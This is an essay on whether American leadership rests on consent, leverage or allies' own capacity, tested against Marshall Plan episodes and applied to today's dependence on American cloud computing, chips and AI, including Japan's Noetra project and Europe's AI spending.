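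Allies deciding whether to pool their researchers and factories with the Americans have an unhappy precedent from the same decade as the Marshall Plan. Britain and Canada contributed research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Belfield recounts that the United States kept both countries out of the decisions and, after the war, denied them access to the bomb.

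## The view that leverage did the work

Britain stayed a close American ally after Congress cut it off from atomic secrets in 1946. It protested and had built its own bomb by 1952, but in those years it also took more Marshall aid than any other country and asked for an American promise to defend Western Europe. This doesn't surprise people who attribute American leadership to leverage. They think weaker states follow a stronger one because they depend on it for things they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as dollars, protection or, today, computing power. In their view, weaker states may sign an agreement and even help to word it, but the agreement only formalizes a dependence that already existed.

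If this view is right, open threats may still be rare, because a finance minister who knows what Washington could withhold may drop a policy before anyone objects to it. This makes the view hard to refute, since its supporters can treat a friendly diplomatic record as a sign of quiet fear. The most useful cases for testing it are those in which someone did make a threat or the weaker side plainly wanted something else.

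In *The Transatlantic Century*, the historian Nolan (2012) accepts that Western Europeans largely invited the Americans in, but adds that Washington also used "pressure, threats, and covert intervention when necessary". Leaving aside the pressure on recipients to limit exports to the Soviet bloc, four episodes from the Marshall years give an idea of how much these methods achieved.

### The Italian election of 1948

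In February 1948, two months before Italy's parliamentary election, the American embassy in Rome asked Washington for a major declaration of policy that would reach every Italian. The embassy warned in its telegram that the Communists were offering voters both Western aid and Soviet friendship (U.S. State Department, 1948). In mid-March a department press officer said that if the Communists won there would be "no further question of assistance from the United States", a statement reported in New Zealand by The Press in *If Italy Becomes Communist* (1948). Even then, Ambassador Dunn (1948) reported in *The Ambassador in Italy (Dunn) to the Secretary of State*, a conservative Rome newspaper complained that Communist speakers were assuring voters the aid would continue.

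Marshall removed the doubt in a speech in California on 19 March. He said that joining the recovery programme was voluntary, so "the people of any nation have the right to change their mind". According to NZPA's *World Situation*, he said that if Italians elected a government dominated by a party hostile to the programme, Washington would conclude that Italy had withdrawn from it.

This was a threat phrased in terms of consent. Normally a government decides whether to leave an agreement, and it can weigh the consequences first. Marshall announced in advance that a vote for the Communist side would count as leaving, whatever its ministers later decided. He had some grounds, since the Italian Communists had denounced the Plan. But Italy had helped to draft the Paris report and was already receiving emergency aid, so it had good reason to expect more, and threatening to stop was coercion by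 the definition used here. The threat was aimed at Italian voters, whose government was on Washington's side and helped to spread the message.

After the election, Dunn reported to Marshall that the Italian government, with the embassy's help, had spent 500 million lire on six million posters about American aid and had printed ten million prayer cards promising that the aid would continue. An anti-Communist group had also written to about 5,000 Italians who received American veterans' payments, warning that the money might stop under a Communist government. Dunn credited the victory to the Italian people and claimed only a supporting role.

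The United States secretly passed millions of dollars to the Christian Democrats and right-wing Socialists. In *Taking Off the Gloves*, Miller (1983) places this funding among the first significant American covert political operations. Washington also sent military advisers and equipment to Italy's internal security forces and planned for a possible civil war. Italians could read Marshall's speech and judge it for themselves, but they could not consent to help they did not know about. The secret money therefore supports the leverage view whether or not it changed the election result.

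A quieter episode the year before fits that view even better. On 1 May 1947 Marshall asked whether the prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, could form a government without the left. De Gasperi replied that Italy could not be governed without the Communists. A week later he resigned, and by the end of the month he had formed a government without them. Miller writes that De Gasperi had concluded he could not get full American support otherwise. Yet the published American records of his January visit to Washington contain no suggestion that he should expel the left, and he had his own reasons to do so, since the coalition was deadlocked on every major question of reconstruction.

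American threats and money probably enlarged the Christian Democrats' majority in 1948 and helped the moderate Socialists who had broken away from the main party, but the vote totals do not show that American pressure decided who won. Polls at the start of the year predicted a Communist victory, and the Christian Democrats won by 17 points, but few left-wing voters seem to have changed sides since 1946. The Communists and Socialists won just under 40 per cent between them that year. In 1948 their joint list won 31 per cent, and a list led by the breakaway Socialists won another 7. The Christian Democrats rose from 35 to 48 per cent, apparently by taking most of their new votes from smaller parties of the centre and right. Those voters had several reasons to unite behind one party, including the coup in Prague, the Catholic Church's campaign and violence by Communist partisans.

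### The Netherlands and Indonesia

The Netherlands is a better test because its government wanted something that Washington had come to oppose. Indonesian nationalists had declared independence in August 1945, and the Dutch had been fighting to regain control. On 19 December 1948 Dutch troops seized the republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and arrested its leaders. Three days later the ECA suspended the remaining recovery aid for the Indies, but not the much larger programme for the Netherlands itself.

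A group of Republican senators led by Owen Brewster wanted to stop that as well. The Senate preferred a milder rule against aiding any country facing United Nations enforcement action, and the Netherlands faced none. But on 31 March 1949 Dean Acheson, who had succeeded Marshall as secretary of state, told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that Congress would not approve military aid for the Netherlands without a settlement in Indonesia. On 7 May the Dutch agreed to let the republic's leaders return to Yogyakarta. On 27 December they handed over sovereignty, keeping only western New Guinea.

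Suspending aid already meant for the Indies was coercion. Acheson's warning was closer to a condition on a new offer, since Congress had not yet voted the Dutch any military aid. Both came just before a very large concession, and it is hard to believe they made no difference. American pressure made the war more expensive, but it was already expensive and was also going badly for other reasons. Dutch troops held the towns but could not defeat the guerrillas in the countryside, the UN Security Council had called for a transfer of sovereignty by mid-1950, and local leaders the Dutch had counted on as partners had turned against them.

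Washington had also been slow to apply this pressure. It had tolerated a first Dutch offensive in 1947, and it became more sympathetic to the Indonesian republic after the republic crushed a Communist revolt in September 1948. The Dutch resented the pressure, but they joined NATO in April 1949, during the dispute, and continued to accept Marshall aid.

### West Germany under occupation

Western Germany had no national government to threaten until September 1949. The American and British military governors signed the 1948 aid agreement for the Bizone, so the United States was on both sides of it. The occupying powers also introduced the new currency in June 1948, controlled foreign trade and decided which factories to dismantle as reparations. When the new Federal Republic signed its own aid agreement in December 1949, the occupiers still held reserved powers over its foreign affairs and trade.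 Because the Federal Republic had no tolerable alternative, little voice and no practical way to leave, its signature is almost no evidence of consent.

Occupation explains how West Germany joined the American-led order better than it explains why the country stayed. Voters returned Konrad Adenauer's strongly pro-Western government in 1953 with a much larger share of the vote, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, just as the occupation ended. The Germans still needed American troops, so a supporter of the leverage view could fairly say that one form of dependence had replaced another. But by then their government could refuse to take part, and voters kept electing parties that wanted to stay in.

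### Power over a network's hubs

In all these episodes, Washington pressured one country at a time. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes pressure that works through networks many countries share.

Suppose 100 banks want to send one another payment instructions. They need 4,950 lines to connect every pair directly, but only 100 to connect each bank to a central hub. The hub is cheaper, and it becomes more useful with every bank that joins. Newcomers therefore choose the hub with the most members, and a bank that dislikes it gains little by leaving on its own. Such a hub can arise without anyone planning it as an instrument of foreign policy. But a government with legal authority over it can order it to reveal who is paying whom, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate. The government can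 also cut a bank off from the other 99 with a single order, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To do this, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman compare bank messaging with the internet to show that both matter. SWIFT, the main messaging service for international bank transfers, is based in Belgium, so the United States can watch its traffic or shut a country out only while the Europeans agree. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions that could demand that other states be cut off.

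Cloud computing fits this pattern well. Three American companies supply about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure. They know who their customers are and how much computing each one uses, and they can close an account. Operators of closed models are in the same position, and may also store users' questions. American law applies to these companies even when the computers are in Frankfurt. A 2018 statute lets investigators demand data from American providers wherever they keep it, and sanctions law lets a president forbid American firms to serve a foreign person or organisation.

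Chips fit the pattern less neatly. No customer's traffic passes through Nvidia and installed chips keep running, so the leverage is over future purchases. Fishman, an American sanctions expert, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that Nvidia provides one, with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. Washington also applies its export controls to many chips made abroad with American tools or software. In 2020 it used these controls to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Open-weight models hardly fit the pattern, because anyone with the file and a computer to run it on can use the model without going through a hub.

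### The case for using leverage now

Advocates of using this position argue that threats are cheaper than aid. Marshall aid cost billions and needed Congress's approval every year, while a tariff threat costs very little if the other government gives in. In 2025 several governments gave in quickly. The European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal in July, partly to keep American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised large investments in return for lower tariffs. "The results speak for themselves," a White House spokesperson said that August, pointing to trade deals, trillions of dollars in investment and foreign leaders eager for good relations. President Trump had compared the United States to a big, beautiful department store and said that "everybody wants a piece of that store".

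Their other argument is that allies have no good alternative to the United States. *Europe Is Stuck With America* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) supports them on this point, though it does not defend coercion. It argues that European governments can buy more European weapons but will find it far harder to reduce their economic and technological exposure to the United States, because they would have to persuade or compel private companies to give up American services and the dollar. A European government that switched to Chinese alternatives would be exposed to Beijing instead.

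Some advocates would make other countries dependent on the United States without threatening them. *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the United States help build data centres and power plants abroad and get the world to price AI output in dollars, as it prices oil. The output would be priced by the token, the small piece of text or other data that models process. Buyers would get infrastructure they could not otherwise afford, and the United States would get lasting demand for its currency and cheaper government borrowing. This is closer to the Marshall Plan than to a tariff threat, though a later president could still use the dependence it created as leverage.

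Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, is mostly pessimistic about American leverage but concedes to its defenders that occasional, restrained use of a network against one country can deter others from crossing the same line, and so avoid a good deal of coercion later.

### Walt's objection

In *The Predatory Hegemon*, the Harvard political scientist Walt (2026) accepts that pressure has produced short-term gains but thinks they will not last. He defines a predatory hegemon as a dominant state that tries to gain more than the other side in every deal, with allies as much as with rivals. In a hypothetical example, one deal might bring the United States 5 and an ally 8, while another brings the United States 3 and costs the ally 1. A benign hegemon would take the first deal because it ends up richer and its ally stronger, whereas a predatory one would prefer the second because it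 gains relative to the ally.

An ally treated this way has a reason to find other suppliers and customers, and Walt argues that it now has more to choose from than during the Cold War. China's share of world goods exports has risen to about 15 per cent, while the American share has fallen to 8. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent in August 2025, the Indian prime minister travelled to Tianjin, China, for a summit with the Chinese and Russian leaders. Canada set a goal of doubling its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. The European Union signed new trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. Most of this is evidence that governments are trying to become less dependent, but not yet that they have succeeded.

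Walt also argues that threats to withdraw protection eventually stop working, because allies stop believing them if Washington never carries them out, and Washington has nothing left to threaten with if it does. This applies less strictly to AI, because a supplier can carry out part of a threat and then reverse it. An American cloud company could slow a ministry's service for a week, restore it, and still be able to threaten a cutoff. But the ministry would then have a strong reason to look for another supplier when its contract came up for renewal.

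Threats also lose force when giving in does not end them, because a government that expects new demands whatever it does has less to gain from meeting the current one. In January 2026 a senior Pentagon official praised South Korea as a "model ally" for its defence spending. The next day, Trump announced that he would raise tariffs on the country from 15 to 25 per cent because its legislature had not yet approved a trade deal (Tabatabai and Drennan 2026, *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*).

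The Dutch case counts somewhat against Walt, since the United States forced an ally to accept a humiliating loss and the alliance survived. But Washington made only one demand and dropped the matter once the Dutch met it. The Dutch also feared the Soviet Union and had no other protector.

### American influence without trust

Besch and Varma (2026) take a middle position in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, a July paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that American power in Europe rested on two things that are easily confused. These are structural embeddedness, meaning the bases, markets, financial links and technology that tie Europe to the United States, and trust, which made Europeans willing to follow Washington politically and lend legitimacy to joint action. Trust has fallen sharply. In many large European countries, favourable opinion of the United States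 dropped by 20 points or more in a single year. The structural ties mostly remain, and Besch and Varma expect them to sustain American influence.

Besch and Varma expect American leverage over Europe to last longer in technology than in defence. Military leverage is shrinking because EU members raised their defence spending by 19 per cent in 2024, to $402 billion, and are buying less from American firms. Technological leverage is growing. A report they cite found that about three-quarters of listed European firms rely on American technology, and more than 90 per cent in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Ireland and Iceland use American cloud providers. As AI becomes more important to economies and armies, Besch and Varma think this dependence could replace military protection as the main source of American power in Europe.

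Besch and Varma also see limits on how far the United States can use its hold over Europe. Europe is the largest foreign market for American technology firms, and switching off a service there would damage those firms and push governments and investors towards European suppliers. In January 2026 Trump backed down from his threats over Greenland after the EU threatened to retaliate and markets fell. The threats also had little support in the United States. Besch and Varma acknowledge that a demand with real American backing, for example over China, would be a harder test of these limits.

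They forecast that relations can settle down without a return to the old trust, but only with predictability, which they doubt the present administration will provide. This condition gives some support to the consent view, because allies can predict what a powerful supplier will do only if it accepts some limits on its own behaviour. Accepting such limits is the beginning of what Ikenberry calls binding.

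### What would decide between them

Walt agrees with Besch and Varma that Europeans are trying to depend less on the United States. They disagree about how much this will reduce American influence, and market shares will be slow to show who is right. Suppose American firms hold 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, the market stays the same size, and a tenth of the contracts come up for renewal each year. If the American share of renewed contracts fell at once to 40 per cent, the overall share would still be 67 per cent a year later. That small drop would seem to support Besch and Varma, even though customers were leaving as Walt predicts. New contracts are better evidence, especially those signed by public services, banks and armed forces, which have the most to fear from a cut-off.

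A second kind of evidence is how well pressure still works. According to Drezner, the United States has used its networks for coercion more often, but its success rate has hardly changed. Its leverage may be weakening, or the country may only be asking for more. In 2018, for instance, it made twelve demands of Iran, eight of them unrelated to the nuclear programme. A fair test would compare similar demands on similar countries over time.

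Drezner also warns that current dependence does not prove lasting power. Before 2022, American, European and Russian officials thought Russia's gas pipelines gave it strong leverage over Europe, but within a year of the invasion of Ukraine, Europe was buying much of its gas elsewhere. Europe could switch because other countries, including the United States, had gas to sell. Whether it could also switch away from American AI services depends largely on whether European, Canadian or Asian firms can offer good enough alternatives. If they cannot, Europeans may resent the United States for years and still use its AI services.

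Besch and Varma's argument is least able to explain help that nobody can easily force. American sanctions on Russia in 2022 hurt more because European and Pacific allies also froze Russian assets. In March 2026, NATO allies balked when Washington wanted them to help police the Persian Gulf during its war with Iran. With AI, the equivalent would be allies reporting dangerous incidents promptly or stopping their companies from reselling restricted chips. A government that depends on American computing may sign a promise to do these things and then put little effort into keeping it. If allies keep buying American AI but stop giving this kind of help, it will show that they depend on the United States, as Besch and Varma argue, but that this dependence gives Washington little influence, as Walt argues.

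## The view that followers need capacity of their own

People who hold a third view of American leadership think a weaker country's agreement has value only when that country is able to refuse. A government that signs a promise to Washington and then neglects it may have been unable to refuse openly. Supporters of this view want followers to build enough capacity of their own to make a refusal believable.

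Much of the historical support for this view comes from Alan Milward, a British economic historian. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945-51* (1984), Milward used archives from six countries to argue that Western Europe owed its success partly to an economic interdependence it had created for itself, which allowed each country's own plans to flourish. American officials had been more ambitious, wanting the aid to break down national barriers, create one large market and prepare the way for a federation, with the OEEC as the first stage.

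Milward thought they largely failed, because the aid was "not in fact important enough to give the United States sufficient leverage". *The implicit theory of historical change*, Lynch and Guirao's (2011) study of his work, sets out his reasons. European governments were short of dollars in 1947 because they were importing machinery for large modernisation programmes. They had promised voters jobs and welfare, and hardly any would have cut these programmes to save dollars. Milward believed that without aid, most would have tightened their economic controls and carried on.

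The American historian Michael Hogan disagreed. He argued that people were already consuming so little that fragile coalition governments could not have survived without the aid. Lynch and Guirao report in *The Intellectual Legacy of Alan S. Milward* that Milward answered with import figures for six countries. He calculated that four could have bought the same value of American machinery and raw materials without the aid and still had gold or dollars left to import more food than in 1947. The other two, France and the Netherlands, would have had to keep food imports at the 1947 level. If Milward is right, more countries had a tolerable alternative than American officials believed. But he made this calculation four decades later, and French ministers facing the winter of 1947 could not have been so sure they had one.

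Governments could also resist by complying on paper. Britain proposed the OEEC's programme for freeing trade. The programme scored each member by the share of its 1948 quotas on private imports that it had removed. The score left out tariffs and everything governments bought themselves. By Milward's reckoning, a score of 100 per cent in 1959 meant that West Germany had freed only 14 per cent of its imports from other members.

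### Britain pays off its debts

Britain's use of its counterpart funds shows how a recipient could make the American veto over spending nearly useless while leaving it formally intact. If Britain asked to spend the money on a power station, the ECA could question the site, the cost or the energy policy behind it, but a request to pay off government debt involved no project to question. The ECA could still refuse, but then the money would sit in the account, with much the same result as paying off debt held by the central bank. The British government could then build the power station out of its ordinary budget, over which the ECA had no veto.

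Britain used $1,707 million of the $1,763 million it withdrew, or 97 per cent, to reduce its national debt, according to figures in Crafts (2011), *The Marshall Plan: A Reality Check*. France put 71 per cent of its much larger withdrawals into production. Crafts adds that Washington made no serious attempt to dissuade the Labour government from nationalising industries, because Britain was too important an ally.

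The French and Italian governments had a different sort of protection, because Washington badly wanted moderates to stay in power in both countries. It therefore had to release their counterpart funds and could not use the money to influence their domestic economic policies. This complicates the view that followers need capacity of their own, since these governments gained bargaining power from being weak.

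### Britain keeps the OEEC weak

The State Department wanted the OEEC to be more than a meeting place. Its telegram early that year called for a council of national representatives and "a strong and active secretariat under a leading figure" (State Department, 1948). The members instead gave the highest authority to the Council. It took decisions unanimously, according to Blueprints of Hope, a history website at Utrecht University, so any government could block a proposal. On the day the organisation was founded, Caffery (1948) reported that Belgium would chair the Council, a Frenchman would be secretary-general and Britain would chair the seven-member Executive Committee, which prepared recommendations for the Council. Sir Edmund Hall-Patch held the British post until 1952.

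Britain was open to some changes. In January 1949 Bevin and Cripps told Harriman that they would accept stronger direction by ministers, and Cripps suggested a group of five under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian prime minister. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that Harriman concluded they still had reservations about the operating organisation. The following month ministers from nine countries agreed on a group of eight under Spaak, as Papers Past's *DECISIONS REACHED AT PARIS* reports. The negotiators would now be more senior, but they would still answer to their own cabinets.

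A year later Paul Hoffman, the head of the ECA, went to Paris seeking progress to show Congress. He asked the members to stop charging foreigners more than domestic buyers for the same goods, to set up a common payments system, and to appoint Spaak as a powerful head of the OEEC. Cripps was the chief opponent, according to Time's *Economics: Veni, Vidi, Period*. He said that Labour could not raise coal prices at home three weeks before an election and that he had to study how the payments plan would affect the sterling area, the mainly Commonwealth countries that traded in pounds. He rejected Spaak outright because Spaak had attacked Britain for moving slowly on integration. Dirk Stikker of the Netherlands got the job, with vaguely defined powers. When asked in Washington how the trip had gone, Hoffman acknowledged that he had not prevailed.

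Hoffman got a payments system later in 1950. The European Payments Union let a country use a surplus with one member to cover a deficit with another, and gave automatic credit to members in deficit. But it let members discriminate against American exports, and Washington had to put in dollars so that the sterling area could take part. Milward traced this concession to 1949, when Britain devalued the pound and threatened to retreat entirely into the sterling area. American officials then realised that they had more at stake in Britain's trade with the rest of the world than in its role in Europe.

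Britain could bargain like this even though Lynch and Guirao describe it as the country most dependent on Marshall aid. It was far from self-sufficient, but it could trade elsewhere and had an ally that needed it.

Britain's veto could not stop other countries from going ahead without it. CVCE's *The inadequacy of the international organisations* (2012) explains that by 1950 the French government thought the OEEC was not up to the task of integrating Europe. That May the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a joint authority over coal and steel with powers of its own, and six countries created it without Britain. Milward accepted that American pressure had helped to turn France towards a partnership with West Germany. But the design was French, and it was meant partly to secure German coal and coke for France's industrial plan.

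### Carney's case for the middle powers

At the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, made a modern case for the ability to refuse. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that countries like Canada had always known that the rules-based order was partly a fiction, since the strongest exempted themselves when it suited them. They went along with it because American hegemony helped provide open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. He compared them to a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer does not believe the Communist slogan in his shop window, but displays it to avoid trouble.

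Carney argued that this bargain had broken down because great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, an idea that Farrell, in *Weaponized Interdependence*, recognises as close to his own. A middle power that negotiates alone with a hegemon accepts what it is offered and competes with others to be the most obliging. Carney called this "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". But he said that a world of self-sufficient countries would be poorer and more fragile, and that countries could protect themselves more cheaply by sharing the cost. He proposed different coalitions for different problems.

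He gave AI one sentence of its own, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies). He did not say what they would build or who would pay. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) described the speech as by far the best statement of the middle-power position by a Western head of government but, as its title suggests, called for more realism.

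### Modular sovereignty

*Middle power AI agency*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, contains a much fuller plan. Its premise is that no middle power can match the United States or China at every layer of the AI stack. It recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others instead aim for "modular sovereignty", building enough capacity at the most important layers that no single supplier can dictate to them, and continuing to buy the rest.

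| Approach | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Build together | Large training runs, some basic model research, computing power, testing, energy and shared datasets |
| Control nationally or within companies | Applications, deployment, language and uses specific to one industry |
| Buy or borrow | Advanced American chips, and American, Chinese or other open-weight models where buyers can adapt them cheaply and securely |

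The partners would concentrate on physical and industrial AI, which runs robots, factories and infrastructure. American companies are less entrenched there than in general-purpose models, but China is very strong, accounting for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price and suggests focusing on hospitals, power grids, water systems, railways, ports and defence, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than what it costs.

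The main tool Brookings proposes is joint procurement. Participating governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for a set period and open their tenders to one another's companies. Suppose a firm needs €300 million to develop a control system for power grids and earns €10 million on each one it sells. A country with ten grid operators offers it at most €100 million, so it cannot raise the money. If four such countries sign contracts to buy, the firm can expect €400 million and borrow against the contracts before building anything. It could not borrow against a joint declaration in favour of European AI.

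Public buyers in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year, so moving 1 per cent of that would direct €20 billion a year to the partners' firms without new taxes or common borrowing. These early customers would also produce the operating data that industrial models need. But World Trade Organization and EU rules limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings suggests using their security exceptions, though doing so would probably lead to legal disputes.

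### Noetra and its American chips

Japan has the project closest to this plan. Noetra, a company with 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, began full-scale work in July 2026 on a Japanese model for robots and other machines. Its participants include Fanuc and Yaskawa, two large makers of industrial robots, and several of Japan's biggest banks. It plans to build a model for language and reasoning first, then by fiscal 2028 one that also handles images, video and sound, and around fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space. The Japanese government's FRONTia programme, which selected Noetra, commits one trillion yen in all, including 387.3 billion in the first year, according to the market research firm IDC (2026).

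Japan's factories hold data that nobody else has, but rival manufacturers do not want to hand theirs over. Brookings suggests federated training, which would keep the raw data in each plant. Each company would train a copy of the model on its own premises and send only the parameter changes to Noetra, which would combine them. Japanese developers would also get the trained weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* reports, so no foreign supplier could switch the finished model off.

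Nvidia, however, is supplying the whole computing system, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The site will also have 13,750 Nvidia central processors and draw 140 megawatts (NVIDIA, 2026). Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028.

The risk to Noetra from American restrictions will therefore change over time. Until the chips arrive, the United States could stop the main cluster altogether by refusing to license them, leaving Noetra with the smaller Japanese computing centres it is starting with. Once they are installed, the United States could still restrict repairs, software and the next generation of chips. By 2030 Japan could have a model that it fully controls and still need American permission to train a better one. Brookings concedes that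 Noetra would give Japan leverage but not independence in computing. It recommends joint stockpiles of chips, support for manufacturers such as Rapidus in Japan and Samsung in South Korea, smaller models that need less computing, and open-weight models as a fallback.

### What Europe is spending

Europe has set aside more public money than Japan but has achieved less with it. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centres. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion in public money, about half from the EU and half from national governments, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The first are unlikely to open before the middle of 2028.

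Brookings compares these sums with the more than $700 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to invest in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. At that rate, the five companies would spend the full €30 billion (about $35 billion) in 18 days.

The comparison is a little unfair, since those companies serve customers worldwide and Europe does not need to match them to keep its hospitals running. But Brookings estimates that even a programme confined to industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It proposes a common European bond to fill part of the gap, but the EU budget rules require unanimity, and opponents would probably challenge the borrowing in court. Procurement looks more promising, mainly because the money is already in national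 budgets.

### Duplication, partners and retaliation

Critics can fairly ask why the middle powers should pay for their own models when they could download Chinese open-weight ones that are close to the frontier and cost very little to use. Brookings agrees that these models weaken the case for building another general-purpose one, and recommends spending only where the buyer needs to trust the operator. Noetra does not follow this advice strictly, since it will begin with its own language and reasoning model. The project may need a model that understands Japanese well, but this model also has more substitutes than any other part of its work.

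The partners may also be unable to stay together. EU members compete over where data centres will go and whose company will lead, and Japan and South Korea do not fully trust each other with technology. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, an attempt at a European cloud. Airbus had capital, customers with binding orders, and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American firms.

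The OEEC had trouble of this kind despite its habits of cooperation. In a Truman Library interview, Hall-Patch recalled that when the Korean War made raw materials scarce, Britain went to President Truman on its own and insisted on access, disregarding the other members' interests. A chip shortage would tempt Japan or Germany to do the same.

Brookings would give members access to shared computing in proportion to what they contribute, and let a supermajority decide how to divide the largest sums. This is sensible, but it removes the veto that Britain used against Hoffman, so each middle power would have to let the others overrule it to gain the ability to refuse Washington.

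American retaliation is the most serious danger. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or hint that military protection depends on compliance. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling members of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. It appeared to be aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among American allies.

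Brookings replies that the dependence is mutual, since American companies need European chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. But it also says the partners should not use these supplies to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If Washington is sure that the Dutch and South Koreans will never withhold anything, their supplies will protect them less than Brookings hopes. Britain got better terms in 1949 after threatening to withdraw into the sterling area, and American officials took the threat seriously because they thought Britain might carry it out. Stockpiles and software that can move between clouds are a safer response, because they make an American threat less damaging without threatening anyone.

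### A leader willing to allow it

All of this requires some American patience. Noetra needs Washington to allow the export of the chips that are supposed to make Japan less dependent on the United States, and the Europeans will be buying chips from the same company. The United States was similarly patient in 1950, when it set aside $350 million of Marshall aid for a payments union that discriminated against American exporters, because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union and had learned that it could not have them entirely on its own terms. An administration that regards every independent project as disloyal could stop the middle powers before they had built much.

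Followers also need something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has memory chips and the EU has a very large market. Most countries have nothing comparable, and they would get little from a coalition that, under the Brookings rules, shares its computing power according to what each member contributes. Kenya or Bolivia might prefer a supplier in Tokyo to one in California, but would have no more say over the terms.

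## What produced the Marshall Plan's results: money, conditions or know-how

Depending on which of the three views of American leadership is right, the aid bought enough growth to spare Europeans a fight over how to divide income, American influence over their policies, or fairly little. By 1951 income per head in Britain, France and West Germany was more than 10 per cent above its prewar level. After the First World War, the same economies had taken sixteen years to recover that far. Economists agree that the recovery happened but disagree about how much of it the Plan caused, and how.

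### Too little money to explain the recovery

Milward's doubts about growth rest on arithmetic that Crafts sets out in his review of the evidence. Aid averaged about 2 per cent of the recipients' output. If a country's buildings and machines are worth twice its annual output, investing all of that aid would add 1 per cent a year to its capital stock. By the usual rule of thumb, 1 per cent more capital yields about 0.35 per cent more output, so the aid would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. The assumption that all the aid was invested is generous, since only 12 per cent of the shipments were machinery and vehicles, while 26 per cent were food, feed and fertiliser. However, a government that received free wheat could spend more of its own money on investment.

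Estimates from the actual record are close to this. Crafts reports that each dollar of aid raised investment by about 36 cents, and that this investment was unusually productive, so growth rose by 0.3 percentage points a year. De Long and Eichengreen, who used an earlier version of the same estimates, put the effect at half a point. An extra half point a year left incomes about 2 per cent higher after four years, a useful gain but too small to have turned stagnation into a boom.

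De Long and Eichengreen point out that in the last quarter of 1946, Western European railways were already loading 97 per cent as much freight as before the war. This was well before Marshall's speech, so the Plan did not rescue Europe by repairing its railways.

Coal was the most serious shortage, and De Long and Eichengreen estimated how much damage the loss of American coal could have done. Western Europe got about 7 per cent of its coal from the United States during the Plan. Their estimate assumed that coal-burning industries produced half of all output and could not use less coal per unit of output. Without American coal, those industries would have shrunk by 7 per cent and the whole economy by about half as much, a loss De Long and Eichengreen put at no more than 3 per cent.

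That sum leaves out knock-on effects, since less coal means less steel and fewer goods made from steel. To include them, De Long and Eichengreen used a 1950 table of what sixteen sectors of the Italian economy bought from one another. When they removed Italy's $72 million of American coal, industry lost 6.8 per cent of a year's production and transport lost 7.3 per cent. Farming and services lost nothing, so total output for the year fell by 3.2 per cent. They consider even this estimate too high, because it assumes that factories could not switch fuels and idled workers would find no other work.

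Crafts is less sure that shortages were unimportant, especially in Germany, where some historians argue that the Plan mattered a good deal to the cotton mills and the electricity industry. The calculation also leaves out politics. De Long and Eichengreen suggest that without aid, governments could have kept factories running by importing less for consumers and more for industry. That may be sound economics, but Hogan, arguing against Milward, thought weak coalition governments could not have survived that sacrifice.

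### How 2.5 per cent could settle a dispute

De Long and Eichengreen therefore agree with Milward that the aid was too small to work through investment, repairs or raw materials. But Milward concluded that Europe would have recovered at much the same pace without the Plan. They call this overstated, because a small sum can have a large effect on a political dispute.

After the war, different groups together claimed more than the economy produced. Workers wanted higher wages, owners wanted profits, taxpayers resisted new taxes and bondholders wanted their savings back. A government that prints money to satisfy everyone causes inflation. Each group has a reason to hold out in the hope that another will give way first, which economists call a war of attrition. De Long and Eichengreen put the aid at about 2.5 per cent of recipients' output and asked how much of the necessary sacrifice it could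 remove. The first two rows of the table show their cases, with output set at 100. The third row adds a case in which the groups are much further apart.

| Total claims | Sacrifice needed without aid | Sacrifice needed with aid of 2.5 | Share removed by the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5 | 2.5 | Half |
| 107.5 | 7.5 | 5 | A third |
| 125 | 25 | 22.5 | A tenth |

The aid could do a lot for countries that were already fairly close to a settlement, but very little for others. It also gave countries a reason to settle sooner, since a government facing inflation could not draw on its counterpart funds until the Americans thought it had a workable plan to stop the inflation.

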